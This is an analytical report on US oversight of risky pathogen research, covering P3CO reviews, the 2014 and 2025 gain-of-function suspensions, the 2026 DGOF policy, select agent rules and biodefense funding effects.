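Experts disagreed about whether the experiment would have qualified otherwise. Syra Madad, a member of the biosecurity board, thought it "certainly looks like it meets the criteria". The virologist Jesse Bloom did not consider it especially risky, since Covid was already everywhere and had evolved far beyond the strains in the experiment. The university stressed that the hybrid was less deadly than the original virus. But this doesn't settle whether the proposal needed review, because P3CO depended on what people could anticipate beforehand.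 The framework also doesn't specify which strain to use for comparison when a virus combines parts of two.

Other laboratories had done similar work without any public objection from NIH. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to follow P3CO, also gave mice a coronavirus with an Omicron spike. The FDA said this was not P3CO research because the aim was to understand the virus, not to make it more potent. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, responded that any research that might enhance such a pathogen needs review, whatever its purpose. The framework mostly supports Inglesby's position, since it exempts surveillance and vaccine development but has no general exemption for well-intentioned research. The FDA's work might have qualified for the vaccine exemption, because the agency told CBS News that it wanted to use the findings to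 design weakened live vaccines.

A team at the University of Texas Medical Branch, partly funded by the government, also made coronaviruses with Omicron spikes. NIH would have reviewed the team's proposals, but it did not refer them to the department or say why. It may have had a good reason, since these experiments mostly used cells instead of live animals. Still, scientists would have had trouble working out the rule from the three cases. Gillum and Vogel (2022) took the Boston dispute as a sign that both agencies and research institutions were struggling to interpret federal guidance.

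### The biosecurity board's wider definition

On January 27, 2023, nine days after GAO published its audit, the biosecurity board voted unanimously for a set of changes. Its first finding, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), was that the definitions of potential and enhanced pandemic pathogens were "too narrow". Concentrating on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent could lead the department to overlook other research that might start a pandemic.

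The board proposed to lower both conditions from "highly" to "moderately or highly" and to join them with "and/or", so that a pathogen could qualify on either one. The pathogen would also have to be likely to pose a severe threat to public health, the capacity of health systems or national security. A virus like Covid would then clearly qualify. The board also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, with a fast review for urgent projects. It wanted the same oversight to apply to privately funded research.

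These changes would have widened the definition considerably, but they left the likelihood test as vague as before. On the slides NSABB (2023) presented at the meeting, a project would need review if it was "reasonably anticipated" to enhance a pathogen and the result was "reasonably anticipated" to meet the new conditions. The proposal did clearly cover work starting with any pathogen, which would have removed NIH's first reason for not referring the EcoHealth grant.

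Several scientists objected at the meeting. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, said that expected transmissibility was too subjective a standard and required unrealistic foresight. Gronvall predicted that far more research would need review and that some necessary work would slow down or stop. Seema Lakdawala, who studies flu viruses at Emory University, warned that more review would delay the already overstretched surveillance of H5N1. Mark Denison, a board member, thought the draft might be too broad but voted for it with modifications. Kenneth Bernard, another member, argued for the changes, saying that the country had "a lot of oversight on paper, but not really a lot of oversight", as quoted in The San Juan Daily Star's *expert panel votes for stricter rules on risky virus research*.

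Gronvall's objection applies to the old definition too. If scientists can't predict how a modified virus will spread among people, a narrow definition based on such predictions will also be unreliable, and it will miss more risky projects than a broad one.

### What could explain a count of four

Four reviews would be unsurprising if few researchers proposed this kind of work, and there is decent evidence that it was rare. The CDC said it did not typically fund such work and had received no requests for it by September 2022, and the FDA said it had funded none. NIH had found only 21 projects with experiments subject to the 2014 pause. The pause covered only three kinds of virus, but it did not require a virus to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. If that count is a rough guide, the number of projects that might have qualified for P3CO was probably in the tens, not the hundreds.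 Rarity does not fully explain why NIAID referred only two new projects in seven years.

The narrow definition and NIAID's judgment probably both played a part. NIH cited the definition when it explained why it did not refer the EcoHealth grant, but another reader could have applied the same words differently. NIAID also had a conflict of interest, because it was deciding whether to send projects it wanted to fund to a body that might object. But it was not simply protecting its grants, since it did refer two new proposals whose riskiest parts the department, by its own current account, then found unacceptable.

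A fairly simple study could help to separate these explanations. Independent virologists would read a large sample of NIH's pathogen proposals from 2017 to 2024 without knowing which ones NIAID had referred. They would judge each proposal by both the 2017 definition and the board's wider one, and estimate how likely it was to produce an enhanced pathogen. If almost no proposals met either definition, the research was rare. If many more met the board's definition, that would point to the narrow 2017 definition as the explanation. If many met the 2017 definition but NIAID had not referred them, either NIAID was too lenient or it used a higher likelihood standard than the virologists did, and their estimates would show which.

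This study would miss scientists who changed their plans to avoid review, because their final proposals would look harmless. GAO found that when NIAID's committee decided a proposal needed department-level review, the scientists could proceed with it, modify or remove the work in question, or submit a new proposal. Anyone who removed the risky part at this stage never appeared in the department's count. Others may have avoided such experiments when they first planned their research.

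If many scientists did this, P3CO affected much more research than the four projects that were reviewed. It may have prevented some dangerous experiments and some useful ones. NIAID could help measure this effect by publishing how many proposals its committee examined, how many it judged to need review, and how many of those scientists then changed or withdrew. Counting the experiments that scientists never proposed would be harder, and would probably require surveying virologists about what they had considered.

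None of these records would cover privately funded work. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. White House officials could not tell GAO how much enhanced-pathogen research was privately funded, and P3CO did not require any agency to find out.

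## Broad bans on gain-of-function research: which projects were stopped

Under P3CO, officials could approve a dangerous experiment if they judged that its benefits justified the risk. In October 2014 and again in May 2025, the government instead stopped funding a whole category of experiments while it wrote new rules. In July 2026 it made the 2025 suspension a standing ban. The 2014 pause affected about 21 projects. The 2025 order led NIH to suspend more than 40 projects and flag 172 others, partly because the order's definition was much wider and partly because of how NIH's leaders applied it.

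### The 2014 pause on three kinds of virus

Accidents at federal laboratories prompted the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research. The laboratories had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that none of these incidents involved modifying or building a potential pandemic pathogen. But if leading laboratories could make such mistakes with ordinary samples, they could also make them with an enhanced virus.

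Scientists disagreed about what to do. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, a rival group that included the two researchers behind the H5N1 ferret experiments, replied that the work was essential, that scientists could do it safely, and that its risks and benefits were hard to calculate because the results were often unexpected.

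On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government (2014) paused new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route. In answers to scientists' questions, the U.S. government (2014) said it chose these viruses because they threaten human health and spread easily through the air. The pause could apply to any influenza virus, even a mild one. It did not cover work with isolated genes or computer models. It also exempted tests on natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to enhance the virus.

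The pause was fairly lenient. Work under federal contracts had to stop, but the government asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the agency kept accepting applications for such work. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. Epstein notes that "urgently" ruled out research that was necessary but could wait for the new policy.

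NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and asked the scientists for details of their experiments; the final number was 21. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said that ten of these, on flu or MERS, had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Collins called the other 11 "probably obsolete". This probably wasn't true of all of them, since two older bird flu projects later passed P3CO review and received funding in 2019. But the pause, which the government had expected to last less than a year, lasted more than three, and most of the projects without an exception probably never resumed.

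The definition covered only three kinds of virus, but applying it still required judgment. In mid-2016 an NIH committee let EcoHealth Alliance's coronavirus experiments go ahead as not subject to the pause. U.S. Right to Know, citing NIH emails, described the review behind that decision as informal.

### The 2025 order

President Trump signed the second suspension on May 5, 2025. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice to scientists issued two days later, reproduces the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The definition covers research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, provided that the research could also have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes.

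These outcomes nearly match the seven effects in the policies on dual use research of concern. Officials had used those effects to choose which projects on 15 listed agents to review more closely. The White House now applied them to every infectious agent and toxin, and scientists whose projects met the definition lost their funding.

Two details made the definition hard to apply. The word "negative" is missing before "societal consequences", so on a literal reading a successful vaccine project would meet that condition. The definition's opening words also mention only harmfulness and transmissibility, although the seven outcomes include drug resistance. An experiment that makes a bacterium resistant to an antibiotic, but no deadlier or more contagious, therefore achieves one of the seven outcomes but arguably does not fit the opening words.

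NIH applied the order much more strictly than it had applied the 2014 pause. It immediately stopped accepting applications for DGOF research. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) of June 18 announced that the agency would end support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. It would not consider requests for exceptions. Scientists had 12 days to check their own projects and report any that NIH had missed.

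### Which grants NIH suspended, and who chose them

By late July 2025, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House, NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Neither earlier definition would have affected the tuberculosis grants. The DURC list of 15 agents did not include the tuberculosis bacterium, and the 2014 pause covered only viruses. Critics of the suspensions point out in Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year but is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

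NIH flagged 12 of the 22 tuberculosis grants under the outcome that covers resistance to treatment and evasion of detection. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. For example, a scientist might grow the bacterium in a low dose of an antibiotic and sequence the survivors to learn which mutations protected them. This experiment produces resistant bacteria, so it fits the literal wording of the outcome, but resistant tuberculosis is already common outside the laboratory. Other suspended studies aimed to weaken the bacterium.

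Some of this work might still deserve a review, because a strain that resisted the last effective drugs would be a serious problem if it infected a laboratory worker. But that is a reason to examine the particular drug and strain, and the order's definition did not require anyone to do so.

NIH and its critics disagree about how the list was compiled. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that Memoli overrode the agency's experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had considered safe. According to an NIH post on X, which appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH's leaders had asked staff at NIAID, its infectious disease institute, to identify every project that could fall under the definition. NIH says the staff did so, but then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which projects really were DGOF and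 shortened the list. Memoli then ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with final decisions to follow under the new White House policy.

Both sides agree that the staff removed projects and that Memoli put them back, but they disagree about whether the staff were supposed to judge the projects at all. NIH's June notice supports the staff's reading, because in it NIH announced suspensions of projects "meeting the definition", and someone has to judge whether a project meets it. In its May notice, NIH had asked scientists to look for "potential" DGOF research, which is closer to Memoli's reading.

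Memoli's approach of listing every possible case and sorting them later would have been reasonable for a short pause, when it would do little damage. NIH had told scientists to expect the new policy within 120 days, but the White House took more than 14 months. The suspended scientists were still waiting for final decisions when the policy came out.

The dispute also gives a rough idea of how much the definition itself mattered. About a quarter of the suspensions, nearly a dozen of some 40, seem to have resulted from Memoli's instruction, since NIAID's staff had read the same definition and left those projects out. The staff had presumably listed most of the others. If so, the definition's wider wording explains most of the suspensions, although political pressure may have led the staff to read it more broadly.

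### The definition in the 2026 policy

The U.S. Government dated its new policy July 20, 2026, and released it about a week later. It replaced the DURC policies, P3CO, and the 2024 policy that was meant to succeed them. It also explicitly moved from a list-based approach to a "risk-based" one.

| | 2014 pause | 2025 order | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Influenza, MERS and SARS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin | Almost any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can do harm |
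| Outcomes covered | More harmful or transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route | Seven outcomes | The same seven, slightly widened |
| Required likelihood | "reasonably anticipated" | Research must "seek or achieve" an outcome | "substantial risk" is enough |
| Size of harm | Not specified | "significant societal consequences" | "significant negative societal consequences" |
| Exceptions | Urgent need, decided by the agency's head | None, under NIH's rules | None for DGOF research |

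The definition now excludes very few agents. A biological agent can be any microorganism, or part of one, that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment, so a fungus that rots fruit would count. The outcomes are also broad. Scientists often adapt a human virus to mice to test vaccines in them, and this changes the virus's host range, which is the fifth outcome.

Whether research counts as ordinary or dangerous therefore depends on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines this as a substantially negative effect on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a trade restriction on an important farm product, so research could qualify without any risk to human health. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of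 financial losses.

A definition like this can cover cases that a list would miss. If an American university applied for federal money to synthesize horsepox today, the project would fit the seventh outcome, recreating an extinct agent. Reviewers would then have to decide whether the project could seriously harm society, a judgment the DURC policies did not require.

### The line between banned research and reviewed research

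The policy bans federal funding for DGOF research but allows "potential DGOF" research after a review. Both categories use the same seven outcomes and the same size of harm, and differ only in how likely an outcome has to be. Research is DGOF if it seeks or achieves an outcome or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, and potential DGOF if it "could potentially" result in one.

The policy partly addresses GAO's complaint that nobody had explained how likely an outcome had to be under P3CO. An experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They don't need to be confident that it will happen, but the phrase excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This seems to be the standard for potential DGOF research, though the wording doesn't match exactly.

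The policy does not define "substantial risk", and this omission matters more because the term determines what the government may fund. Suppose an experiment has a 2 percent chance of making a dangerous virus more transmissible. Experts might call this highly unlikely, in which case the experiment needs no review. If the chance were 20 percent, the risk would clearly be non-trivial, so the experiment would need at least a review. If the risk were also substantial, the experiment would be ineligible for federal money. Two reviewers who agreed on every scientific fact could still disagree about whether a 20 percent chance is substantial.

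The policy is also confusing about benefits. A footnote acknowledges that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and calls for weighing this benefit against the possible harm. The policy also says that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products. It isn't clear whether a large enough benefit can take a project out of the banned category, or whether benefits count only when reviewers consider potential DGOF research.

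Another sentence, in the policy's definitions, almost contradicts the two-category system. The policy permits potential DGOF research after review and requires scientists who propose it to submit a plan for reducing the risk. But the sentence rules out using such a plan to let either DGOF or potential DGOF research go ahead. The drafters probably meant that scientists must change their experiments until no real chance of DGOF research remains. If reviewers apply the sentence literally, though, potential DGOF research could become nearly as restricted as DGOF research.

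### Attestations, the review body and audits

Scientists first decide whether their project is DGOF or potential DGOF research, and must attest to this in writing before applying for federal money. If it might be, they write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits with a committee of at least five members at their institution. If an agency is considering funding the project, the scientists and committee complete a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The agency sends these to a single review body for the whole government, which should normally respond within 90 days. Urgent projects can get a review within 30 days if their benefits exceed their risks and they are needed for a declared emergency or national security.

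Federal agencies set up this body and its members include officials, although the policy calls it "independent" and "third-party". It makes recommendations, but the funding agency still decides, much as under P3CO. It will be more open than the P3CO group, because the government must name its members and the body must publish a report on its recommendations every year.

The review body can also check projects that nobody referred to it, which the P3CO group could not easily do. Each year it "may" audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations, in which scientists state that their work is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF. The policy sets no minimum, so the review body could comply without auditing any. Suppose that scientists submit 10,000 negative attestations in a year and 20 are wrong. The review body would examine five of the 20 on average if it audited 25 percent at random, but most likely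 none if it audited 1 percent.

The threat of an audit may still affect what scientists propose. They can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years if they deliberately submit a false attestation or fail to recognize and report DGOF research that arises unexpectedly. Answering "potential" when in doubt brings extra paperwork and a delay. Many scientists will therefore refer harmless projects to be safe, and some will choose a different experiment.

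### Computer-designed agents and private money

The ban does not apply to purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of foreign concerns. The policy would allow a scientist to use an AI model to design a viral protein that evades antibodies, but it would apply if she then asked for federal money to put the protein into a virus.

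This exemption is defensible because a design on a computer can't infect anyone, and banning such work could affect much of ordinary biology. The 2014 pause also left out computer modeling. But the exemption fits poorly with the policy's own account of harm, which includes an "information hazard", or knowledge that could help someone do damage. If the scientist published her design, a person with no federal grant could try to build it.

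Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not call for a ban on using it in hazardous biology projects. The White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The monitoring itself does not require scientists or software developers to have a design reviewed.

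The ban also covers only federally funded research. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must check all their research, whoever pays for it. They must report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF work to their main funding agency each year, but they do not have to stop it. Boston University's Omicron experiment, which the university said it had paid for itself, would probably have to be reported if reviewers considered it potentially dangerous. A company with no federal funding does not have to report such work, although the government encourages it to adopt similar oversight and warns that refusing could affect its chances of federal money later.

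These reports could give officials some of the information on private research that they lacked when GAO asked for it, but will not show what companies outside the federal funding system are doing. According to the policy, stopping all DGOF research in the United States would require further legislation, and an interagency group is to explore the options. Epstein similarly concluded that the government could have extended the 2024 policy to private research only through new legislation or new regulations under existing law.

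### The arguments over a ban

Supporters argue that some experiments are so dangerous that no review should be able to approve them. The U.S. Government presents the policy as a way to stop research with the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits". The health department praised the new rules, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) stressed that every scientist is responsible for weighing the benefits and risks of each experiment. Marc Lipsitch had cautiously supported the 2025 order because such research could start a pandemic, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

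Epstein describes a principle that could justify a narrower ban. A 2013 framework for H5N1 research allowed funding only if the enhanced virus could also evolve naturally. Creating a pathogen that would almost certainly never arise outside a laboratory adds a danger and does little to prepare for a natural outbreak. Epstein criticized the 2024 policy for omitting this principle.

Epstein's principle would rule out "mirror life", which means microbes engineered from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. These microbes could in theory threaten all life on Earth. The 2026 policy bans federal funding for creating them, although scientists disagree about whether a ban is needed now. Drug-resistant tuberculosis, by contrast, evolves in patients all the time, and doctors need to understand it. A definition based on Epstein's principle could therefore have barred mirror life without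 stopping most of the tuberculosis grants.

Many researchers object mainly to the breadth of the definition. After the 2025 suspensions, the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organizations, warning that the halted grants included work long seen as essential to public health (ASM, 2025). In July 2026, the society objected that the new policy defined several categories of research so broadly that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to infectious disease. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. According to Huxiu, Gigi Gronvall, who had opposed the biosecurity board's wider definition in 2023, told Science that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

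The tuberculosis suspensions lend some support to this complaint, since they show that officials can apply such a definition to common laboratory methods. The 2026 wording improves on the order's by requiring the consequences to be negative, and uncertain cases now go to expert reviewers. But better facilities and training would not fully answer the supporters' argument, since the 2014 accidents happened in some of the country's best-equipped laboratories.

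### Where the policy stood in December 2026

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to set up the review body. Two sections of the policy give different deadlines for issuing guidance, one of 120 days (November 17, 2026) and the other of 180 days (January 16, 2027). NIH told scientists to expect guidance within 120 days. No announcement of the guidance or the review body had turned up by early December, so it is unclear whether the agencies met the October and November deadlines.

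NIH said in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the grant suspension would end once the guidance and the review body were in place, and that it could then process the flagged projects under the new policy. In early September 2026, more than 14 months after the June 2025 notice, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the projects as paused. Huxiu reported that month that the paused work included some antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. It is unclear whether any projects have resumed since.

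If the review body clears most of the tuberculosis grants without changes, that would support the NIAID staff who tried to keep some of them off the list. If it requires major changes or finds that many are DGOF research, Memoli's caution will look more justified.

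## Funding and compliance costs attached to a threat list

The policies on gain-of-function research could only delay or end a project, but other American threat lists also brought funding. After the anthrax mailings of 2001, scientists who studied anthrax had to follow many more security rules but could also apply for much more funding. Congress tightened the rules and raised the budgets at almost the same time, which makes their effects on research hard to separate.

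### The select agent rules

*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces the rules to a 1995 incident. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, faked a laboratory's letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of laboratory cultures. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria, but he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

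In 1996 Congress told the health department to list the pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. From 1997, anyone who shipped or received one of these 42 select agents had to register with the CDC, but laboratories that kept old stocks without moving them did not. So when the FBI asked which laboratories held anthrax bacteria after the 2001 mailings, the CDC's list of laboratories was probably incomplete.

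In October 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which barred certain people, including fugitives and anyone convicted of a serious crime, from possessing select agents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 made laboratories register the agents they possessed and used, allowed federal inspections, and required a security check on each person with access. It also added agents that threaten crops and livestock to the list. By the end of 2012, the government had registered more than 400 facilities and approved about 13,000 people for access.

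For years, the same controls applied to every agent on the select agent list. After a 2010 executive order, officials put 13 of the most dangerous in a top tier, which requires three physical barriers, intrusion alarms and ongoing assessment of staff. Agents rarely leave the top tier or the main list. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper on the select agent rules, found that officials had changed the top tier only twice, each time by adding an agent, and had published no criteria for removing agents from the main list.

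When the CDC posted the revised rules, Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that carrying them out would cost each institution an estimated $23,400 to $730,400 in the first year. Less is known about the indirect effects. In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) heard from scientists and safety staff that some institutions had given up select agent research, partly because of the expense of security and paperwork, and that others had cut back on visiting scientists. The interviewers spoke to a limited number of people and could not say how common these decisions were.

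The rules may have improved security, although this is also hard to measure. Morse writes that laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010, and none of theft, but there is no similar record from before the rules to compare this with. Someone with microbiology training could still collect many of the listed agents from nature.

### The growth of biodefense money

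NIAID's biodefense spending rose from $33 million in 2000 to $1.66 billion in 2005, according to the agency's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), a set of answers to critics. Most of the increase came in 2003, when the biodefense budget rose from $187 million to $1.16 billion.

NIAID distributed this money according to its own list of more than 50 priority pathogens, not the select agent list. Anthrax, plague and Ebola were on both lists, so research on them was eligible for the funding and subject to the security rules. But NIAID's list also included *Salmonella* and drug-resistant tuberculosis, which were not select agents, so scientists who studied these could receive biodefense money without following the select agent rules.

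### Anthrax and Ebola research before and after the laws

In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of whether the two laws had harmed research. They examined papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus from before and after the laws, excluding papers the rules would not affect, such as review articles. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients and is not a select agent.

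Scientists published more papers on both select agents each year, more scientists entered the field, and more organizations took part. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) also reports no mass exodus of American scientists and no sign that a few "gatekeeper" institutions had come to dominate the work.

However, turnover among authors also increased, unlike with *Klebsiella*, and many of the newcomers did not stay. Morse suggests that some may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees, in which case the turnover may reflect the number of new students more than the effect of the rules.

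The biggest change was in the number of papers per million dollars of US funding. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) gives the averages, from which one can work out the cost of a paper:

| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | Papers per $1 million, after 2002 | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
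| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But *Klebsiella* papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive, which the select agent rules can't explain. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

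Even these figures are rough, because the researchers could not match particular grants to particular papers. One of their two sources on funding was CRISP, a federal database of research projects. NIAID had warned in 2005 that CRISP was unsuitable for comparing funding across fields, partly because it contained no financial information, so the dollar amounts presumably depended heavily on the other source.

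The results on foreign collaboration are also hard to attribute to the rules. Papers written jointly by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola and less common for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred only in research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, where the select agent rules should have mattered least. Some scientists nonetheless had serious trouble working across borders. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant reported that Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said her laboratory had spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. Hensley attributed part of the difficulty to other countries copying the American rules.

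### Whether the money alone could explain it

A sudden increase in funding can reduce the number of papers per dollar even if no rules change. For example, a field might receive $10 million a year and publish 100 papers a year, each three years after it was funded. If funding jumps to $100 million a year, the field will still publish about 100 papers a year for the next three years. Its output will fall from ten papers per million dollars to one, although nobody has become less productive. The effect fades as the papers funded by the increase come out.

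The new money also paid for different work. NIAID emphasized developing products such as vaccines, which can cost a great deal and yield few papers. In 2004, only $477 million of its $1.6 billion biodefense budget went to ordinary research project grants. NIAID's figures imply that the average size of these grants rose from $284,000 in 2001 to $644,000 in 2004, while the average for its grants outside biodefense rose only from $408,000 to $464,000.

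Research outside biodefense provides some evidence that papers become more expensive as budgets grow. According to Scientific American's *Diminishing returns?*, a study for the National Science Foundation found that the resources that produced 100 papers at leading American universities in 2001 would have produced 129 in 1990. This drop in productivity came before the new laws. Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, found that a multi-billion-dollar increase in NIH's budget led scientists to publish 14 percent fewer papers.

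These effects are much smaller than the one for anthrax. But NIH's whole budget only about doubled between 1998 and 2003, while NIAID's biodefense budget grew fiftyfold in five years. An increase that large could have reduced papers per dollar much more, though neither study tested an increase close to that size.

There is also direct evidence that the rules added expense and delay. Morse cites a survey from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for required security upgrades. Hensley told Grant that clearance to enter her Army laboratory's highest-security area took about a month in 1998, but that by 2010 new staff needed six to nine months just to start training in a less secure area. The Army had added its own requirements, so the federal rules did not cause the whole delay. Wilkie reports in *Today's World* that the scientist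 Nancy Connell received $3 million from the Defense Department to study anthrax infection and then waited nearly three years for the strain she needed.

Some researchers told Casman that the paperwork made their work take twice as long. If that was typical and doubled the cost of a paper, it would explain most of the increase for Ebola but leave a nearly threefold increase for anthrax unexplained. Both pathogens were under the same federal controls for most of this period, so the rules don't easily explain why anthrax costs rose so much more. Ebola laboratories may already have had very tight security, so that the rules changed less for them, or anthrax research may have received more of the new money.

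Morse concluded that the rules alone could not explain the rise in cost, pointing to the price of laboratory animals and high-containment work, and to universities that charged more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse was not a neutral observer, having worked at the CDC, which helps to run the select agent program, and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, but the objection is sound. The rules probably did raise the cost of select agent research, perhaps by 50 or even 100 percent, but the fivefold figure for anthrax probably overstates their effect.

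*Klebsiella* was a good control for general trends in microbiology but a poor one for a funding surge, which it probably didn't have. NIAID's funding for research on sepsis and hospital infections grew by 49 percent between 2000 and 2004. *Salmonella* would have been a better control because it was not a select agent, yet its funding grew by 270 percent, partly from the biodefense budget. If *Salmonella* papers became almost as expensive as anthrax papers, the money was mostly responsible. If their cost rose no faster than that of *Klebsiella* papers, the select-agent rules look more important.

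### The 2005 letter from microbiologists

Scientists who worked on other microbes complained instead that biodefense was drawing money and people away from basic microbiology. Altman, Bassler and colleagues made this case to NIH's director in March 2005 in *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*. All 758 signatories had received NIH grants or reviewed applications for them. Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 NIH scientists later joined the criticism.

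The letter compared the grants NIAID awarded in 1996–2000 with those it awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned the main bioweapon agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants on harmless microbes that scientists use as models fell 41 percent, from 490 to 289, and grants on other disease-causing microbes fell 27 percent, from 627 to 457.

NIAID replied that the letter's figures were misleading. The later period was eight months shorter than the earlier one, and the count included only grants from four review panels, although 30 panels were reviewing NIAID's bacterial physiology grants by 2004. The search terms were also unreliable, since more grant summaries mentioned "plague" than involved plague bacteria.

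The difference in length is not enough to support NIAID's case, because the letter's figures still fall by about 32 percent for model microbes and 16 percent for other pathogens when converted to annual rates. The missing panels are a bigger problem for the letter, because applications may have moved to panels that its organizers did not count.

NIAID's own totals look much better. Its budget outside biodefense grew 52 percent, from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005. The number of research grants outside biodefense rose from 3,168 in 2000 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005. NIAID blamed the fall on inflation and a flattening budget. It also said that the biodefense money was new and would have gone to another department if NIH had not received it.

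This mostly rebuts the claim that biodefense took money from other research, but there was at least one exception. According to Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, Congress left the institute to pay $233 million for anthrax vaccine over 2003 and 2004 without funding to cover it. NIAID decided to take half of the 2003 share from outside its biodefense budget.

NIAID's reply is also weaker on model microbes, one of the letter's main concerns. NIAID reported that its grants in bacterial physiology had increased overall, but this total apparently included work on the listed pathogens, so support for research on harmless microbes could still have fallen.

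Scientists moved into biodefense even if no money was taken from other research. The National Academies reported that NIAID's regional biodefense centers involved nearly 500 lead scientists at almost 300 institutions, most of them new to biodefense. Many had presumably worked on other microbes. NIAID did not see this as a loss, because basic findings about one bacterium often apply to others. That seems reasonable for shared features such as how bacteria take in nutrients, but less so for a vaccine against a single pathogen.

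### Project BioShield and the material threat finding

Research grants could not give companies a reason to manufacture drugs for diseases that almost nobody caught. Drug companies told the government that these drugs had no significant commercial market, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Project BioShield*. Congress created the Project BioShield program in 2004 to guarantee a market, with a special reserve fund of $5.6 billion.

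The guarantee depended on an official finding by the Secretary of Homeland Security, who under the U.S. Code assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents and determines which present a "material threat". GAO's *Project BioShield Act* (2009) explains that this means a threat to the US population that could affect national security, and that the health department sets its purchasing priorities from the agents that meet this test. The department could buy a product before it was licensed, but by 2014 the law required enough evidence to expect approval within ten years.

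A company might have two promising drugs, one for anthrax and one for a new virus that has started to spread from bats to people. The company could hope to sell the anthrax drug to the government even if nobody ever caught the disease. It could not sell the other drug through BioShield unless Homeland Security had found the virus to be a material threat. Drugs for naturally occurring diseases could therefore qualify, but only if officials also regarded those diseases as a danger to national security.

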